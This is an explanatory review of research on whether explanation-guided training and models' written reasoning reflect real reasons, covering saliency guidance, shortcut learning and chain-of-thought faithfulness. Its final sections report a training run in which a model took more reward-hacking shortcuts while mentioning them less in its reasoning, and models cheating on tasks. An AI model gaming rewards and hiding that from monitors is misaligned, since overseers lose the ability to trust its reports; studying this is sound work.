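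Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, studied models that assign billing and diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. They compared an ordinary model with one trained to match its attention weights to the passages that experts had marked as evidence. The overlap between attention and the marked passages, measured by an F1 score, rose from 36.6% to 42.2%. When Integrated Gradients was used instead of attention to identify the model's evidence, the overlap rose only from 31.9% to 32.2%. If the model had started to use better evidence, both scores should have risen clearly. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mainly repaired the attention maps.

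### An experiment with three kinds of shortcut

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured the maps and the behaviour separately. They pasted pictures of ten classes of clothing onto photographs of animals and vehicles, so they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the object. They then added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the upper left corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. Depending on the set, the shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. Another set had no shortcut, and each set contained 20,000 training pictures.

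They trained two networks, a ResNet18 that started from random weights and a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet. Each had the usual loss plus one of four extra objectives:

| Objective | What it acts on | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The picture | The right label when only the object is visible |
| Uncertainty | The picture | Equal probabilities for all classes when the object is covered |
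| Invariance | The attribution map | Little attribution outside the object |
| Alignment | The attribution map | A map that matches the object's mask |

A fifth version combined all four. The two map objectives used gradient saliency during training. Afterwards, the researchers made maps with six methods: gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the change in output.

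To measure behaviour, they tested the networks on pictures with random shortcuts. The sufficiency objective did best, especially against patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. The objectives that alter the picture raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and the map objectives by at most 1.6. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each objective's weight based on accuracy on the same kind of test. No objective helped noticeably when the training pictures had no shortcut.

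The researchers also compared accuracy on pictures showing only the object with accuracy on pictures showing only the shortcut. Sufficiency again produced the clearest shift towards the object. It trains on pictures of that kind, which gave it an advantage on this measure, but its gains on complete pictures also suggest a shift towards the object. Invariance and alignment had smaller and less consistent effects.

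The ranking was different for plausibility, measured by the share of the attribution that fell on the object. The map objectives increased it by up to 14 points on average, while sufficiency increased it only modestly. The improvement was clearest for gradient saliency and its two close relatives, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and weaker for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which test the network by removing parts of the picture. One would expect this pattern if training partly changed the gradients without changing what the network depended on.

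The maps did not become reliably more faithful either. The researchers measured faithfulness by removing pixels in order of attribution, once from the highest and once from the lowest, and comparing how soon the label changed. When backgrounds matched the class in 95% of cases, sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance on the object, but faithfulness fell for all six methods. With the patch at 95%, the combined version did well on accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps shifted towards the object more than the network's behaviour did. A map of the original network could be very faithful because it highlighted the patch.

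They attribute the pattern to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less informative once people optimise for it. Agreement with an expert's marks is some evidence of a sound reason when the model wasn't trained to agree, but after such training the agreement is partly a product of the training. The results come from artificial pictures, and better-tuned weights might make a combined objective more effective, but the transformer showed the same general pattern as the ResNet18.

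### Question answering with marked objects

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) provides some of the best evidence for guidance. It introduced the four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues adapted. The models answered questions about pictures, and the marks showed which objects mattered for each answer. For the shifted test, Ying and colleagues changed the mix of question types so that guessing from a question's wording would work less well.

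On computer-generated scenes, where the marks were exact, the results included these:

| Training | Accuracy, usual test | Accuracy, shifted test | Agreement of maps with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4% | 36.8% | 0.29 |
| Random parts of the picture hidden | 71.7% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Sufficiency | 71.9% | 40.9% | 0.16 |
| Alignment | 72.0% | 41.6% | 0.37 |
| All four objectives (VisFIS) | 72.8% | 43.8% | 0.23 |

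VisFIS also improved accuracy on two sets of real photographs. When Ying and colleagues replaced the marks with random ones, accuracy on the shifted test of generated scenes fell to 33.3%, below that of the model trained on labels only. The gain from VisFIS must therefore depend on what the marks contain, whereas other researchers had found that earlier methods of this kind helped just as much with random marks.

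However, the most accurate model had less plausible maps than the model trained only on labels. Alignment alone raised both accuracy and plausibility. Sufficiency raised accuracy nearly as much, but agreement with the experts' marks fell by almost half. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and average plausibility was only 0.14.

Ying and colleagues found a stronger relation between plausibility and accuracy when they separated individual answers by how faithful their explanations were. Among the most faithful explanations, the estimated chance of a right answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among the least faithful, plausibility made almost no difference. They infer that guidance helps by making faithful explanations more plausible. The data fit this but do not prove it, because an easy question could produce both a right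 answer and a clear, sensible map.

The researchers also tested whether several measures of sound reasoning could predict a model's accuracy on the shifted test. Accuracy on the usual test alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted test, and adding measures of sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance gave 0.852, so the added measures did not improve the prediction for this group of models. Accuracy on the usual test is still not enough on its own, since even VisFIS was 29 points less accurate on the shifted test.

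### Better maps without expert marks

In *IMPACTX*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025) guide a network with its own attributions. They first train an image classifier and compute a SHAP map of the evidence for the true label in each training picture. A second branch then learns to predict these maps, and the final classifier uses that branch's internal features along with the original ones. The loss adds the error in the predicted maps to the usual cross-entropy. The method improved accuracy for all three networks they tested on all three collections of everyday pictures.

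The result shows that attributions can contain information that helps a classifier, but it is not evidence that the classifier has better reasons for its decisions. If the first network relied on a hospital marker, its SHAP maps would highlight the marker and train the second branch to rely on it too. The test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so accuracy on them would not reveal the problem. Some of the gain may also come from extra capacity, since the second branch is nearly a copy of the original network.

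Adversarial training takes another route, by discouraging reliance on the fragile patterns that people cannot see. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, showed gradient saliency maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. One version of the network also smoothed its internal feature maps:

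| Training | Enough information | Trust | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, everyday pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students trusted the adversarially trained networks' classifications more, although these networks were about ten points less accurate on ordinary pictures. Adversarial training did improve accuracy on pictures altered to fool the networks, from 4.8% to about 54% for the everyday pictures. Whether the adversarially trained networks' reasons are better therefore depends partly on whether such alterations occur in use. But anyone who used the ratings to find the network most accurate on ordinary pictures would have chosen the wrong one.

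The effect was much smaller for text. Edin and colleagues tried three ways of making their medical coding model more robust, none of which used the experts' marks. Penalising all input gradients raised the overlap of Integrated Gradients with the marked evidence from 31.9% to 33.1%, and training the model to work with most words hidden raised it to 33.4%. Training on adversarial inputs lowered it to 31.4%. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. A new attribution method, which multiplies attention by a gradient-based score, reached 41.5% on the ordinary model, so most of the improvement came from the attribution method rather than from changes to the model.

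### When guidance has helped on shifted data

Guidance has helped mainly when a network relied on a shortcut that failed in the new data. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this by training networks on chest X-rays with and without a planted correlation. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one hospital collection and most of the healthy patients from another. Pneumonia was correlated with the direction of the X-ray beam. Both correlations were reversed in the test sets.

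One method, GradMask, penalises gradients outside a marked region. Another, ActDiff, makes the network's internal features stay the same when the pixels outside that region are shuffled. The table gives AUC on the reversed test sets and, in brackets, the overlap between gradient maps and the marked region:

| Training | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 (0.40) | 0.20 (0.10) |
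| GradMask | 0.74 (0.57) | 0.49 (0.17) |
| ActDiff | 0.73 (0.62) | 0.68 (0.08) |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 (0.38) | 0.21 (0.11) |

ActDiff helped most with pneumonia, though its maps overlapped with the marks slightly less than those of the ordinary network. GradMask had the best maps for pneumonia, but its AUC was no better than guessing. When the training data had no planted correlation, GradMask made almost no difference, but ActDiff reduced AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia.

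The shortcut also has to be separable from the evidence the expert wants the model to use. Covering the background removes a coloured patch but leaves a tint on the object itself, and sufficiency helped less with the tints. Viviano and colleagues note the same limit for X-rays, where a difference between hospitals may also be visible inside the marked region. The remaining evidence must be informative enough to learn from, as it was in the hyperspectral images of leaves but apparently not in the colour ones. The marks must be accurate too, which is a problem wherever experts don't know all the evidence. For example, a mask drawn around the cancer cells in a breast tumour would have taught a network to ignore the evidence in the stroma.

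Finally, the developer has to decide how strongly to enforce the marks. Accuracy on the usual validation set is a poor guide, because a model that relies on the shortcut also scores well there. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal in size, and found that a value ten times too high or too low made little difference on their data. Viviano and colleagues instead tuned their networks on validation images in which the correlation between the shortcut and the label was reversed. A developer who has such images may not need an expert's marks, since Kirichenko and colleagues corrected their waterbird classifiers by retraining only the last layer on a small set of images without the shortcut.

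## Correct answers with flawed written reasons in language models

An expert looking at a heatmap has to guess what the model detected in the highlighted area. A language model can classify a case and also write a reason for its answer. Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, can do this for photographs and scans, with reasons such as "The film shows a shadow in the left lung, which suggests pneumonia". The evidence and its connection to the label are in the text, so a doctor can check the reason much like a colleague's.

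A written reason is text the model produces, unlike an attribution, which is calculated from the model. Language models produce text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, can therefore influence the answer, but reasoning that it writes afterwards cannot. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes chains of thought as a boon for safety researchers, but warns that they do not always reveal the model's actual reasoning.

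A written reason can be correct without having produced the answer. In the X-ray example, a doctor can confirm that the shadow is there and that such shadows suggest pneumonia, but the model may still have based its answer on the hospital's marker. To find out, someone would have to remove the shadow or the marker and see whether the answer changes. Conversely, a model may rely on the shadow but say it is in the wrong lung. In mathematics, by contrast, when a model writes a proof in a formal language, a program can verify every step, however the model found the proof.

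### Physicians' review of GPT-4V

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 207 multiple-choice questions from a diagnostic quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to GPT-4V, an early multimodal model now several generations old. GPT-4V got 81.6% right. Nine physicians, each answering the questions in their own specialty, got 77.8% right from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. GPT-4V's score was not significantly different from the physicians' score from memory.

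The prompt told GPT-4V to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step to an answer. The physicians graded each part as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the official answer and explanation in front of them. Of the 169 right answers, 60 (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one part:

| Part of the written reason | Right answers with a flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|
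| Description of the image | 46 | 27.2% |
| Medical knowledge | 15 | 8.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 21 | 12.4% |

These flaws vary in importance. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause. It may still have had enough other evidence for the diagnosis. In another case, it chose the right answer without a sound reason for ruling out a condition with similar signs, so its answer was partly a guess.

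Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. For 34 questions, Jin and colleagues compared two physicians' grades using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for the reasoning but 0.47 for the image descriptions, where most of the flaws were. Physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the nine specialties. Those who answered fewer correctly may have missed some, so the true share of correct answers with flawed reasons could be higher than 35.5%. Jin and colleagues did not grade the physicians' own reasons, so the study cannot show whether physicians who choose the right answer have better reasons than the model.

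### Reasoning steps in small models

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, analysed 10,734 chains of thought from three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary consumer hardware. Other language models judged each step. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning was as follows:

| Model | Average | Questions that combine several facts | Maths word problems | Science questions |
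|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.3% | 83.8% | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.2% | 59.4% | 59.2% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.2% | 60.5% | 44.3% | 45.8% |

These figures depend heavily on the definition of a flaw. A step scores 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly flawed and 0 if it is wrong. The score for a chain of $n$ steps is the average,

$$\text{RIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

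and Advani counts the chain as flawed if this is below 0.8. One wrong step in four gives 0.75, so the chain is flawed. One wrong step in five gives exactly 0.8, so the chain passes, even if the answer depends on that step. A chain of ten steps can contain two wrong ones and still pass.

The cut-off also makes the rate depend erratically on a chain's length. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A chain then counts as flawed 34% of the time if it has four steps, 8% if it has five, 23% if it has nine and 7% if it has ten. Extra steps can therefore lower the rate as well as raise it. Length alone may not explain Qwen's high rate, which Advani suggests may be due to its longer chains having more opportunities for error.

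The paper's supplement describes the scoring differently. The judge receives some context and answers yes or no on whether that context fully supports the step. A true step would fail this test if the context did not mention it, which might help to explain the high rates for questions that combine several facts. This scoring could also affect Advani's finding that models reason better when they receive relevant context with the question. The context for the maths problems came from a breakdown of the correct solution. If the judge used the same text, a model could score higher just by following that text closely.

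In one of the paper's examples, a model gives the right answer after writing wrong steps. Asked for 15% of 80, it writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, that 80 × 0.2 = 12, and that the answer is 12. Advani points out that the multiplier should be 0.15. The multiplication is also wrong, since 80 × 0.2 is 16. It would be a remarkable coincidence for the two errors to cancel exactly if the model had calculated the answer this way, so 12 more likely came from somewhere else, such as a memory of similar problems.

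Advani's results are good evidence that these small models often wrote steps that a judge rejected, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that at least half of the right answers came from "fundamentally flawed reasoning", because the score does not distinguish a slip from an error that undermines the answer. Advani also cautions that results from three models and three kinds of task may not hold for other small models or tasks.

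### Economics problems with an irrelevant passage

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models, many of them much stronger, on 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics. Each problem had one verified answer and a worked solution. Akimitsu also wrote a second version of each problem with an irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long, that left the answer unchanged. Another language model graded the responses. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the results were:

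| Share of responses with | Original problem | With the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning that matched the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| An answer that followed from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The passage made both answers and reasoning worse, but the answers still followed from the written reasoning almost as often as before. A reader who checked only whether a response was coherent would have missed most of the decline. Models that reason at length by default were more accurate overall, but the passage lowered their accuracy by 11.4 percentage points, which was not significantly less than the 13.9-point drop for models without a reasoning mode.

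The table also shows that, on the original problems, right answers were 4.3 percentage points more common than correct reasoning, so at least 7% of the right answers lacked correct reasoning. Some of those responses contained no reasoning. The actual share is higher if some responses had correct reasoning but a wrong answer. That should be rare, so the actual share is probably far below the shares Advani found for small models.

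The two studies are not directly comparable, because Akimitsu's judge graded the whole derivation instead of averaging over steps. It also had the verified answer, and may have been more lenient with derivations that reached it. A second judge agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample of responses, but both judges could share that bias. Still, the difference between the studies' results is a good reason not to treat a figure such as 50% as a general property of language models.

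### Whether explanation scores track accuracy

Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, used four multimodal models as image classifiers. Each model saw one or five labelled examples from each of two to four classes and then classified a new image. The images showed everyday objects, textures, flowers and pets. The researchers asked for either a label alone or a label with an explanation, in increasingly formal styles up to description logic, a formal language for defining categories.

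Average accuracy fell steadily from 93.8% with a label alone to 90.1% with description logic. The researchers conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone, but most of the fall comes from the smallest model, Qwen3 VL 8B:

| What the model had to produce | Accuracy of Qwen3 VL 8B | Average accuracy of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| Explanation in ordinary language | 92.7% | 93.9% |
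| List of visual features | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| If-then rules | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Description logic | 83.0% | 92.5% |

In Akimitsu's study, asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points. The tasks probably account for the difference. An economics problem takes several steps of calculation, which a model can carry out as it writes, but it may recognise a flower without writing any steps.

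Another language model scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Most scores were only weakly related to whether the label was right. The score most consistently related to accuracy was for whether the explanation named features that distinguish the predicted class from the others. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.30 to 0.35 for the three less formal styles and 0.21 for description logic. Logical coherence had the highest correlation, 0.36 for explanations in ordinary language, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ranks. For description logic, its correlation was 0.04, which is not statistically significant.

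These correlations may also overstate how well a good explanation indicates a correct label. The judge was given the image, the possible classes and the model's label, so it could often detect a wrong label. If a model labels a daisy as a rose, the judge is unlikely to rate the explanation as naming what distinguishes a rose. People who rate attributions have the same problem when they can see that a label is wrong. The researchers found reasonable agreement on most criteria between the judge and three people on 192 cases, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the people could recognise wrong labels too.

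The explanations scored higher for their writing than for their content, averaging 4.95 for readability and 4.84 for coherence but only 3.62 for mentioning the important things in the image and 3.69 for naming distinguishing features. In one case, a model identified a flower correctly but gave the wrong number of petals.

With five examples per class instead of one, accuracy rose by 7.0 points and the explanations' score for distinguishing features rose by 0.26. So accuracy and the quality of written reasons can improve together when a model gets better evidence, as accuracy and attribution quality can.

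### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

Judges who read only a model's written reasons can find errors in them, but cannot see what the answer depended on. Removing part of the evidence tests this more directly. In *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* (2024), GPT-4V answered exam questions with and without their images. It answered 76 of 98 questions about patients (78%) correctly from the question text alone, and adding the images did not improve accuracy.

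If GPT-4V had begun its answers to those 76 questions by describing the image, a doctor could easily have assumed that the diagnosis rested on that description, even though the patient's history was enough to reach it. This may explain why flawed image descriptions often came with right answers in the study by Jin and colleagues, although they used different questions and did not remove the images. The test is also limited because a model that can answer without an image may still use it when it is there, just as a network can rely on either of two redundant cues.

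Other researchers have removed the text instead. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* (2026) describes a study of six models on 56 cases involving the brain and nervous system. Accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 76.8% with images and text, and from 21.5% to 63.1% with images alone. The models clearly depended on the text, though some could still diagnose many cases from the images. All of these tests used older models, and newer ones may interpret images much better.

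Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors*, looked for signs of unfaithful reasoning in the text that models wrote. Three models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, sorted intensive-care records into eight categories by the type and order of breathing support each patient had received. The researchers treated incorrect and unfaithful reasoning as separate problems. In an example of incorrect reasoning, a model might conclude that a patient was on an invasive ventilator because nobody had inserted a breathing tube, although invasive ventilation requires one.

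To study unfaithfulness, two reviewers read the reasoning for 80 records that the models had classified correctly. They looked for mistakes that a model later corrected without acknowledgment and for illogical justifications presented as sound. They found both in all three models. A silently corrected mistake is fairly good evidence that the answer did not come from the step as written. But agreement between the reviewers was generally low, even though they had helped define the errors. The study is therefore better evidence that these errors occur than of how often they occur.

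Pungitore and colleagues also added a false hint to the prompt, naming a wrong category as the probable answer and asking the model to mention the hint if it used it. Accuracy was generally lowest with a hint. Mistral Small made the fewest errors in its written reasoning, but changes to the prompt, including hints, affected its accuracy more than the other models'. The researchers measured the hint's effect on accuracy, which shows that it mattered but not how often the models admitted using it.

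### Penalties on written reasoning

Training can make written reasons look better without improving what a model does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are ways to get a high grade in training without doing the task as intended, usually called reward hacking. The full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), analyses the case, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

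| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, every 100 at the start would become 126 by the end. The number the model did not mention would rise from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would fall only from 89 to 80. The drop in suspicious words therefore greatly exaggerates even the change in what the model disclosed.

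In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model wrote about shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Similarly, when training penalises attributions, the attribution maps can improve more than the model's behaviour does. Google cites the reasoning result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But at the end of training, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful for finding them. The run was also small and not part of any model that Google released.

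The rates of flawed reasoning in GPT-4V and in small models should not be applied to the strongest models of late 2026. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) cites a recent report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This improvement in behavior doesn't show whether the models' written reasons have become more correct or more faithful.

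Written reasoning may also become a less complete record of how a model reaches its answers. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models. If models do more of their reasoning this way, a written reason could be correct in every sentence but omit much of what determined the answer. Researchers could still remove an image or add a false hint and see whether the answer changes, because these tests do not rely on the model's written reasons.
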